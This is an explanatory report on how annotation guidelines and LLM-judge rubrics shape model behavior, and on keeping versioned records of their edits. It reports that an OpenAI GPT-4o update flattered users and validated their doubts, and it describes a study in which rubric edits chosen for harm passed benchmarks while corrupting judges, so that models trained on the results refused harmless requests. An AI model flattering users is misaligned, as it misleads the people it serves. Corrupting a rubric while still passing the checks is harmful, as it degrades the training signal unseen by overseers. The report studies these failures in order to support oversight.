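# Change control and audit trails for annotation guidelines that define model behavior

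## What are annotation guidelines, and how do they reach a model's behavior?

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that tell human raters how to label, score or rank an AI model's outputs. Developers of large language models hire raters, often through outside companies, to compare several answers to the same request and mark which is better, as defined by the guidelines. Training then pushes the model toward the kind of answer the raters favored, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In many pipelines, a second language model now does some or all of the rating, using a written list of criteria.

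A developer can therefore change how a model behaves by editing a document, without changing any code. Software companies and clinical trials have procedures for changes of similar importance, and this report uses two terms from those fields. *Change control* is a set procedure for proposing, reviewing, approving, releasing and, if necessary, reversing a change. An *audit trail* is a lasting record of who changed what, when and why, with the earlier text preserved. A team can have either without the other. It might review every edit but keep no copy of the old wording, or log every edit to a shared document that anyone can change without approval. How much of each a set of annotation guidelines needs depends on how strongly the text affects the model and how hard an edit is to reverse.

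### One sentence, from guideline to answer

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from the language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors did the labeling. The researchers instructed them, among other things, to reward answers that showed epistemic humility by admitting what the answerer did not know.

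A labeler ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt from best to worst. With humility in mind, a labeler might put a cautious answer above a blunt one. The researchers then broke each ranking into pairs, so that nine answers gave up to 36 comparisons. Each comparison holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, but not the sentence about humility, which is now reflected only in the pattern of which answers labelers preferred.

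OpenAI next trained a reward model on the comparisons, which came from about 33,000 prompts. A reward model is a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual mathematics for this step is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out as follows. Each answer $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability

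$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's score, the logarithm of its strength, which can be any positive or negative number. The fraction on the right is the logistic function, written $\sigma$, applied to the gap between the two scores. It converts any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

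Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. For one comparison, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\theta$ the reward model's adjustable parameters. If the chosen answer already leads by two points, the loss is 0.13 and little happens. If it trails by two, the loss is 2.13 and the parameters move a good deal. The guideline enters this equation in exactly one place, the decision about which answer gets the subscript $c$.

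In the last step InstructGPT wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to score higher. The score that such training tries to raise is the *reward signal*. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the core of the objective was

$$r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

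with $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the starting model gives to it, and $\beta$ (0.02 in their runs) the strength of the penalty.

When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. It discussed the ball's size, weight and density, and mentioned only at the end that the ball might obliterate the pumpkin. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode completely. They suspected that the hedging came partly from their instruction to labelers to reward humility. Labelers may have rewarded hedging as a result, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The researchers based this suspicion on hand-picked prompts and called for more study of how different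 instructions affect the labels and the model. The next section covers controlled tests of wording.

### Two wordings of one rule

An invented example shows how little it takes to reverse a label. Answer A to the pumpkin question is "It will almost certainly burst." Answer B is "Nobody can say, since it depends on the ball, the speed and the pumpkin." The rule on humility exists in two editions:

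- Edition 1: Prefer answers that acknowledge uncertainty.
- Edition 2: Prefer answers that acknowledge uncertainty where the outcome is really in doubt.

A rater who follows edition 1 puts B first. A rater who follows edition 2 puts A first, because A answers the question and B gets no credit for caution when the outcome is hardly in doubt. The seven words added in edition 2 therefore swap $y_c$ and $y_r$, and every such pair that used to train the reward model to favor hedging now trains it against hedging.

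An edit made halfway through data collection causes a worse problem if both batches of labels go into one dataset. Suppose a share $q$ of the labels on such pairs favors A. The loss is then lowest where $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = q$, which means a score gap of $\ln(q/(1-q))$. With 70% of labels for A, the gap is 0.85. With an even split, the gap is zero, so the reward model scores answering and hedging equally, which neither edition of the guidelines called for. Nobody could tell this apart from ordinary disagreement among raters using the labels alone, and such disagreement is common. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A *version tag*, a mark on each label naming the edition of the guidelines behind it, would separate the two cases.

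### When a language model does the rating

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often weighted, by which a person or a model scores an answer, and an *LLM judge* is a language model that applies a rubric in place of a human rater. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the judge's score directly as the reward signal, with no reward model trained on preferences in between. Each prompt had its own rubric. In one variant the judge checked every criterion separately and the reward was

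$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $k$ the number of criteria, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ equals 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Criteria carried verbal labels that the researchers turned into numbers: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall".

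Under this formula, the scores of the two pumpkin answers depend on how the criteria are labeled. For example, one criterion could be "states the most likely outcome", which only A meets, and the other "names factors that could change the outcome", which only B meets. If the outcome criterion is Important and the factors criterion is Essential, A scores 0.7/1.7, or 0.41, and B scores 0.59. With the labels swapped, A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.41.

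An edit to an LLM judge's rubric takes effect with the next batch of answers the judge rates, whereas a human-labeling project has to gather new comparisons and refit the reward model before new wording has any effect. The effect of a rubric edit can also be hard to predict. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from a second variant, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. Without a weighted sum, a reviewer can't calculate in advance how changing a criterion will affect the rating.

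Language models wrote these rubrics, so the most important text may be the instructions the models followed. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, and there is one for each of some 20,000 medical prompts and about as many scientific ones. The instructions for the science questions, which Lambert reprints, define an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the answer. Changing that definition would change thousands of rubrics.

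The choice of judge also matters. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges and found that changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in scores. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) reports that the quality of the rubrics often mattered more than the judge's strength for agreement with human experts. These findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. An audit trail that records the rubric but not the judge's name and version therefore omits part of what shaped the model.

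### Four kinds of text

Developers write several kinds of documents about how a model should behave, and people easily confuse them. The documents differ in who reads them and how they affect the model.

| Text | Who or what reads it | How it reaches behavior | What restoring the old wording does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior specification: a developer's general document on how its models should behave | Staff, the public, sometimes the model during training | Mostly through training, by way of the data and guidelines that staff base on it | Nothing to a trained model until someone retrains it |
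| Annotation guidelines | Human raters | Through training, by way of labels | Corrects future labels; old labels and trained weights stay |
| Rubric for an LLM judge | The judge model | Through training, by way of scores | Corrects the next scores; trained weights stay |
| System prompt: text that a developer puts ahead of the user's message | The deployed model, in every conversation | At once | Undoes the edit from the next conversation on |

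The four should be kept apart because their edits are undone in different ways, as the last column shows. A developer who regrets a line in a system prompt can simply delete it. Undoing a line in the annotation guidelines means finding the labels that raters gave under it, discarding or redoing them, refitting the reward model, and repeating the reinforcement learning from a copy of the model saved before the bad labels came in. Going back to an older copy without retraining is less work, but it loses everything else the model has learned since. Restoring a rubric's old wording changes the judge's scoring immediately, but the updates made in the meantime are already in the model's weights. Further training under the restored rubric may bring the model back, though not necessarily to exactly where it was. Restoring the text of a rubric undoes the edit only if the rubric is used purely for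 evaluation, since the developer can then score the stored answers again.

The same kind of document can reach a model in different ways. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, has a language model choose the better of two answers using written principles, so each principle serves as a rubric. OpenAI has trained reasoning models to refer to its behavior policies, which brings a specification into training without any rater. Parts of a specification may also take effect immediately, through the prompt. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a commentary on the first edition of OpenAI's specification, Lambert reads most of the document as rules for formatting and filtering RLHF data but expects other parts to reach the model inside the prompt, above anything an outside developer can write. He points out that outsiders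 do not know exactly how the specification is turned into instructions for raters. To find out whether an edit is reversible, a reviewer has to ask at what point the model encounters the text, whatever the document's title.

### InstructGPT's changing instructions

In an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues write that OpenAI's instructions to its labelers "evolved over the course of the project" as the researchers gave feedback, changed the fields that labelers filled in and came to understand better what they wanted to measure. They also amended confusing or inconsistent passages. They dropped a question on whether an output was "potentially harmful" because it forced labelers to speculate about how people would later use the text, and replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. Because the fields changed, not every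 prompt has an annotation for every field. Labelers could also ask the researchers about doubtful cases in a shared chat room, and an answer given there works like an amendment to the guidelines even if nobody copies it into the document.

The largest difference was between OpenAI's instructions for training labels and those for the final evaluation. For training data, OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Evaluators could still prefer an answer that was *much* more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task was not in a high-stakes field such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice.

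The researchers did not put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they feared it would then refuse innocent ones too. They left the problem to later work. The finished model behaved much as the training instructions would suggest. The researchers wrote that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it mostly did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

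The paper is open by the standards of the field, but the excerpts it prints come from the final evaluation, and its appendix passage on labeling instructions does not give the dates of the edits or the wording they replaced. Readers can learn that the instructions changed and roughly why, but they cannot match a given label to the version of the instructions behind it.

### Who may rewrite the instructions?

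Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, because they wrote the labeling instructions and ruled on the edge cases. Whether they should have done so depends on the role of raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of that role, each with different consequences for who may edit the guidelines.

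On the *extension* account, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. A designer who disagrees with a label has no reason to keep it, and is just as free to rewrite the instructions. Change control here protects designers from their own mistakes and inconsistencies. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category, but objects that telling labelers to ensure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves them to guess whether that means company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words.

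On the *evidence* account, raters know something the designers do not, such as whether a dosage is correct or what a community finds offensive. Guidelines then resemble the questions in a survey. Clarifying a question is legitimate, but nudging raters toward the answer the designers expected spoils the evidence. Someone competent to judge the measurement, perhaps a physician or a survey methodologist, should therefore control the wording. Labels from before and after an edit may also be answers to different questions.

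Researchers disagree about how much evidence labels contain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise and fatigue among the things that human judgments vary with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that raters often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from cues in the task. When they filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, the wording of the guidelines is one of those cues, and editing the guidelines can create the preferences they were meant to record.

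Under the *authority* account, raters settle a question because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative sample of the public whose verdict binds the developer even when the developer disagrees. The designers may choose the question and the counting method at the start, but they must not interfere afterwards. A developer who rewrites the instructions after seeing unwelcome results takes back the raters' authority. On this account, changing the instructions partway through would require the consent of the raters or some independent body.

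Coyne recommends choosing an account separately for each quality a developer wants to instill. Tone can follow the designers' taste, since it is their product. Accurate medical advice requires evidence, and deciding whether a model should take a stance on a contested election requires authority. If editing rights follow the same approach, one guideline document may need different approvers for different chapters. A product team might be allowed to change the passage on tone but not the one on politics.

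All three accounts assume that raters do what the document tells them, and they may not. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. To the extent that they follow their own values, edits to the document matter less than the arithmetic above implies, and the choice of raters matters more. InstructGPT's hedging suggests that raters do follow instructions, if its makers are right about the cause.

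Coyne also warns of developers who advertise their raters as independent while keeping control of the outcome, so that the raters seem responsible for harm when they are not. A developer could easily keep that control by quietly editing the instructions. Without dated copies of the earlier wordings, it would be hard for an outsider to prove this or for an honest developer to disprove it.

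## Can a change of wording alone change what a model does?

The suspicion that a line about humility made InstructGPT hedge was based on a few hand-picked prompts. Several research groups have since run controlled comparisons, changing only the text of a rubric or a question. Most of these experiments measure only the resulting judgments, and only a few also train a model under each version of the text.

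### Drift that a benchmark misses

A team that edits a rubric will often check the new version against a benchmark, here a fixed set of answer pairs for which it already knows the preferred answer. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, measured what happens on other data. They define preference drift by two conditions. Let $\text{Agr}(R, D)$ be the share of pairs in dataset $D$ on which a judge using rubric $R$ picks the same answer as a trusted reference. An edit from $R$ to $R'$ causes drift if

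$$\text{Agr}(R', D_{\text{bench}}) \ge \text{Agr}(R, D_{\text{bench}}) - \epsilon$$

$$\text{Agr}(R', D_{\text{target}}) < \text{Agr}(R, D_{\text{target}}) - \tau$$

Here $D_{\text{target}}$ is the data on which the developer will use the judge, $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance and $\tau$ is a margin. An edit meets the definition if the benchmark score holds while agreement on $D_{\text{target}}$ falls. The definition allows any positive $\tau$, so the size of the fall matters more than whether the edit qualifies.

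The researchers built four pairings from five public preference datasets, each matching a benchmark with outside data. The two helpfulness pairings used UltraFeedback as the benchmark and took their outside data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. One used real-world questions and the other used creative-writing requests. For harmlessness, one pairing used PKU-SafeRLHF as the benchmark and RMB as the outside data, and the other used Anthropic's hh-rlhf as the benchmark and PKU-SafeRLHF as the outside data. The main judge was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The researchers later gave the same rubrics to Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 as judges.

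The study included two kinds of edit that were not meant to do harm. For "Overfit", an automated editor revised the rubric solely to raise accuracy on the benchmark. For "Random", a language model wrote variants that followed guidelines drawn from the original rubric, with no feedback on how they performed. All eight resulting rubrics scored slightly higher on the benchmark than the originals, by 0.2 to 3.6 points. Qwen3-14B's accuracy outside the benchmark changed as follows.

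| Benchmark | Outside data | Accuracy with original rubric | Change with "Overfit" (points) | Change with "Random" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, real-world questions | 61.9% | −1.5 | −4.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, creative writing | 59.1% | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 82.6% | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | −4.7 | −2.1 |

Seven of the eight changes are losses, but the way the rubrics were chosen makes this look worse than it is. Each method could propose up to 30 candidates. For Random, Ding and colleagues took the candidates that matched the original on the benchmark and kept the one with the lowest accuracy on the outside data. The last column therefore shows close to the worst of 30 innocent edits, not a typical one. It is unclear whether they did the same for Overfit. They write in one place that every method used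 this selection rule, and in another that Overfit used no outside data during its search. Both can be true if the rule applied only to the final choice.

The final figures come from 1,000 fresh test pairs per dataset, so luck in the selection cannot alone explain the losses. The smallest losses may still be noise, because an accuracy near 60% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

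The other two judges give a better idea of what an unselected edit might do, since nobody picked the rubrics for their effect on those models. Outside the benchmark, accuracy fell in nine of the sixteen comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in one. The changes ranged from −5.0 points (Gemma, Random, on RMB) to +8.1 points (DeepSeek, Overfit, also on RMB). An ordinary edit can evidently move a judge's accuracy by several points in either direction on data the team never checked.

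A net change in accuracy also understates how many verdicts changed. If a judge newly gets 100 of 1,000 pairs wrong and 90 others right, its accuracy falls by one percentage point, but 190 of its verdicts have changed.

Edits found by deliberately searching for harmful ones did far more damage. They cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy outside the benchmark by up to 9.5 points on helpfulness and 27.9 points on harmlessness, while its benchmark scores stayed roughly the same.

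An obvious defense is to require rubrics to pass a second benchmark. Ding and colleagues tested this by accepting only those rubrics from the harmful set that also passed on another dataset. The loss shrank on three of the four pairings, from 9.5 points to 4.3, from 4.6 to 2.5 and from 7.1 to 4.8. On RMB the loss stayed at 27.9 points, even though the judge's score on the second safety benchmark had risen from 86.9% to 89.2%. Taking a majority vote among three judges recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 points, probably because all three used the same rubric. These stress tests used edits selected for harm, so a second benchmark may well catch a larger share of honest mistakes, but passing two benchmarks does not prove that a rubric is safe to use elsewhere.

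### Rewording that keeps the meaning

The edits above changed the rubric's requirements, at least in emphasis. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether judges also respond to edits that change nothing of substance. The judges read a written safety policy and the record of an AI agent's actions, then rule the actions safe or unsafe. The researchers rewrote the policy by rearranging sentences, swapping in synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not") or moving the exceptions into their own section at the front. Three annotators compared the old and new versions on six points, such as the force of a prohibition and the scope of its exceptions, and all three had to agree that nothing had changed.

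Judges sometimes give different verdicts when they read the identical policy twice, so Weng and colleagues subtracted that noise. The remaining share of changed verdicts was 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini (too little to distinguish from zero), 3.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Moving the exceptions had an especially large effect on DeepSeek, changing 9.1% of its verdicts. In one case, moving an irrelevant exception reversed the verdict on an agent's refusal of a clearly illegal request.

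Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of those changes went from unsafe to safe, so the judges do respond to the policy's content. But for Claude Haiku, tidying the layout had about a fifth of the effect of loosening the rules.

A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra changes under the same-meaning rewrites but still responded strongly to the lenient policy. Stronger judges may therefore be less sensitive to rephrasing alone, though this is only one model, and its verdicts were inconsistent on 6.3% of repeated readings.

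In one of the study's smaller tests, Weng and colleagues added administrative details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, and 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini, the most affected, also changed 6.8% of its verdicts with no edit, so part of its 10.5% may be noise. The direction of the changes suggests that noise doesn't explain all of them. The researchers think the judges took the added details as a sign of strictness. Printing the version tag and approval history at the top of a rubric may therefore change the scores. It is safer to store the tag with each label, outside the text that the judge reads.

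The effect of rewording also depends on the type of answer a judge has to give. In *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), 25 judges received each request in two wordings, for example "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Beyond the judges' own noise, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they answered yes-or-no questions of fact, 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant passage. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat only the coherence and factual results as firm, because several judges came from the same vendor and probably share weaknesses. They also did not have outsiders confirm that each pair of wordings asks for the same judgment, as Weng and colleagues did.

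Even the numbers assigned to a rubric's levels can affect a model's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the numbering but kept every definition the same, then converted the scores back to the original scale. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the judge's converted scores agreed with its earlier scores no better than two runs on the unchanged rubric agreed with each other. A developer who reverses a scale so that 5 is best instead of 1, perhaps to match another team's forms, therefore needs to test the change.

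Some evidence suggests that better engineering can make a model less sensitive to wording. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) presents a method called RULERS, which translates a rubric into a locked scoring specification and then adjusts the distribution of the scores. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, its results stayed relatively stable when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the criteria, while methods that passed the raw rubric to the judge shifted more. Locking a specification protects against accidental rewording. Deliberate changes to a criterion can still affect the scores, as they should, since a judge that ignored them would be useless.

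### From the rubric to a trained model

Ding and colleagues trained models only on labels from the original rubrics and the harmful ones. Qwen3-14B labeled 20,000 answer pairs per dataset under each rubric. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. When DeepSeek-V3 compared the resulting Llama models' answers on the outside data, it chose the model trained under the harmful rubric in 40.2% of comparisons on real-world questions and 41.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF. A rate of 50% would mean no difference. Some answers had shrunk to a single word, and some harmless requests were refused.

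The damage also appeared when models were trained and tested only on the benchmark's own kind of data. They won 43.1% and 33.7% of comparisons, although the judge's benchmark accuracy had held up. A judge can be equally accurate on a fixed set of pairs under two rubrics, yet prefer different answers under each across the much larger set used for training.

Nobody in that study trained a model on labels from the Overfit or Random rubrics, so for ordinary edits, it is still an inference that the changed labels would change a model's behavior. The inference is reasonable because DPO trains on whatever labels it receives, but the size of the effect is unknown. A two-point shift in a judge's accuracy may cause no visible change in a model, or a strong change in one narrow kind of answer.

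In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) held the answer pairs and their labels fixed and changed only a rubric that the model saw during training. They placed the rubric, a list of things to prefer and avoid, before both answers in each pair. They showed it less and less often as training went on and removed it for testing, so any remaining effect had to be in the model's weights.

The rubric's text clearly changed the training itself. Chen and colleagues measured the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters, over 7,253 answer pairs with and without the rubric. The cosine between the two directions, which equals 1 when they coincide, was only 0.74 to 0.79. In a short pilot, they compared two criteria of nearly equal length, one about sound reasoning and one about clarity. On a test of multistep reasoning, the model trained with the reasoning criterion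 solved 17 problems that the other missed, and missed 6 that the other solved. However, the better of the two models did no better than one trained without a rubric.

Chen and colleagues' main test of an edit added seven words to a rubric. The old rubric forbade unsupported assertions but left open whether "common knowledge" counted as support. The new one called for "explicitly sourced common knowledge". They continued training the small model Qwen3-4B twice from the same copy, once with each version of the rubric, using the same pairs, settings and random seed.

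| Test | Old rubric kept | Seven words added |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning, % correct) | 18.05 | 17.80 |
| MATH-Hard (% correct) | 63.82 | 63.72 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, score) | 6.419 | 6.825 |
| Arena-Hard (% of comparisons won) | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| WildBench (real user requests, score) | 3.781 | 3.836 |

Only the MT-Bench score changed much. Further training under the old rubric had lowered it from 6.93 to 6.419, and the gain recovered only part of that drop. The comparison used a single random seed, and the feedback that inspired the edit came partly from the test items. The result fits the modest claim that a small edit can shift one score noticeably and leave most others where they were.

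The matched design is more useful than the numbers because, without the branch that kept the old text, a reader would have credited the edit with a gain of almost three points on BBH that came from extra training. RubricOpt's rubric is also unusual in that it is given to the model as context during training and changes no labels, so the experiment does not show what a change to rater instructions would do.

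### Do people respond to wording as LLM judges do?

Far fewer experiments have varied the wording given to human raters. The closest is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, in which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short routes driven by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. One group answered a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" A second answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to make people count only the points won along the way, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

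Each group had nine people. The question about outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift in choices in the intended direction, and the question about decision-making did not. But when the researchers trained a reward function on each group's answers, both reworded questions led to near-perfect driving more often than the neutral one did.

In a follow-up with random events on the grid and ten people per group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to weigh where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the question significantly shifted them toward judging the quality of the driver's decisions. Guideline writers face the same risk of unintended effects, though judging routes on a grid is very different from judging a chatbot's medical advice.

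In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for labeling hate speech and offensive language, then trained a text classifier on each set of labels. The version of the form affected how the classifiers performed. The versions differed mainly in how they structured the task, so the finding is more about the form's design than the wording of a rule.

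Longer instructions don't necessarily help human annotators. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), annotators who received fuller descriptions, counterexamples and notes on unusual cases did no better than those who received minimal text. By contrast, *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that adding examples and context to a rubric significantly raised LLM judges' agreement with people, although the gain depended on the subject and the judge. The first study used images and the second used text, so the contrast is only suggestive.

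Han and Kim (2026) give a stronger warning in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They had five LLM judges apply existing rubrics, then had a language model rewrite more clearly the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement with one another by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses produced almost none of that gain, so the method had found the right clauses. Yet the judges' ratings came no closer to those of human experts. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's preset criteria.

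Han and Kim compared the judges with existing human ratings and did not ask people to work from the rewritten rubrics, so they did not test whether people would find the new clauses clearer. Their result does show that agreement among LLM judges is a poor stand-in for agreement with people. A team that first tests new rater instructions on LLM judges may therefore be misled by a good result.

Human raters and LLM judges may respond differently to a change of wording. An LLM judge receives the whole rubric again with every item, while a person reads the guidelines once or twice and then works largely from memory. A rater who already knows a rule might not notice that its clause has moved to another page. A person can also ask what a sentence means, as InstructGPT's labelers did in their chat room. People may also think about what their labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier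 studies in which annotators overrode their own judgment when they believed their answers would train an AI, because they wanted to teach it good norms.

The percentages measured on LLM judges should not be applied to human raters, especially those for renumbered scales and relocated exceptions. Evidence on both LLM judges and human raters supports the general claim that the wording of a question can change the answers and the model trained on them, but there is much less evidence for humans.

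### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Two incidents at OpenAI show how changes to a training signal can affect a product with hundreds of millions of users. Both involved reward signals, and neither is known to have involved an edit to rater guidelines. They are relevant because a guideline edit also affects a model by changing what training rewards.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

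The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

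OpenAI has not published the real weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless one by one can combine badly. Suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and three separate changes each give flattery an extra 0.4 points. The honest answer still scores 0.6 points higher with any one change in place, and 0.2 higher with any two. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training begins to push the model toward flattery. Testing each change alone would not have revealed the problem.

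OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch but did not test it for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since changed its launch rules.

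OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the update made the model more sycophantic. An audit trail covering only the specification's wording would have missed the cause, because the changes OpenAI suspects were in the training process.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a first repair, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started returning to the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI could go back because the earlier model still existed and was only days out of date.

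Tracing the cause was harder than removing it. OpenAI offered only an early assessment that each of the changes "may have played a part". This difficulty is common when changes ship together. Three changes allow eight combinations, including none of them, and testing the old model and each change alone covers only four. Revising a dozen rules in annotation guidelines at once creates the same problem with many more combinations. A log that lists each edit separately can narrow the search but cannot establish the cause.

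### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

The other incident was much less harmful, and OpenAI traced it much further. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) begins with the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further at the time.

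Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they clustered in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses mentioned goblins, on average, nearly 80 times as often as other responses did.

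The prompt alone might have explained that, but OpenAI also looked for a cause in training. It used its coding agent Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI had wanted playfulness but had unknowingly been rewarding the creature words. It has not said whether a written rubric, a trained reward model or something else produced those scores.

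OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more frequent in training samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the others, and describes a loop that can strengthen it. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, and the model uses it more often. Some of its answers then become examples for a later round of training, which strengthens the tic further. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

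For annotation guidelines, the most important part of the case is that the behavior spread. If a rule for one product, language or personality rewards behavior that can spread to every other setting, a check confined to the original setting will miss part of the effect, and review by the team that owns the rule may not be enough. How far this holds for other kinds of behavior is uncertain, since a favorite word may spread more easily than a habit of giving legal advice.

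The investigation also depended on records that a developer might not keep. OpenAI located the problem by sorting its traffic by personality, and identified the cause by comparing answers under separate reward signals. That comparison would have been much harder if OpenAI had stored only a single combined score for each answer. Version tags on human labels would allow the same kind of comparison.

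OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favored mentions of creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed this while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to reduce these mentions.

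## How do rater instructions change in practice?

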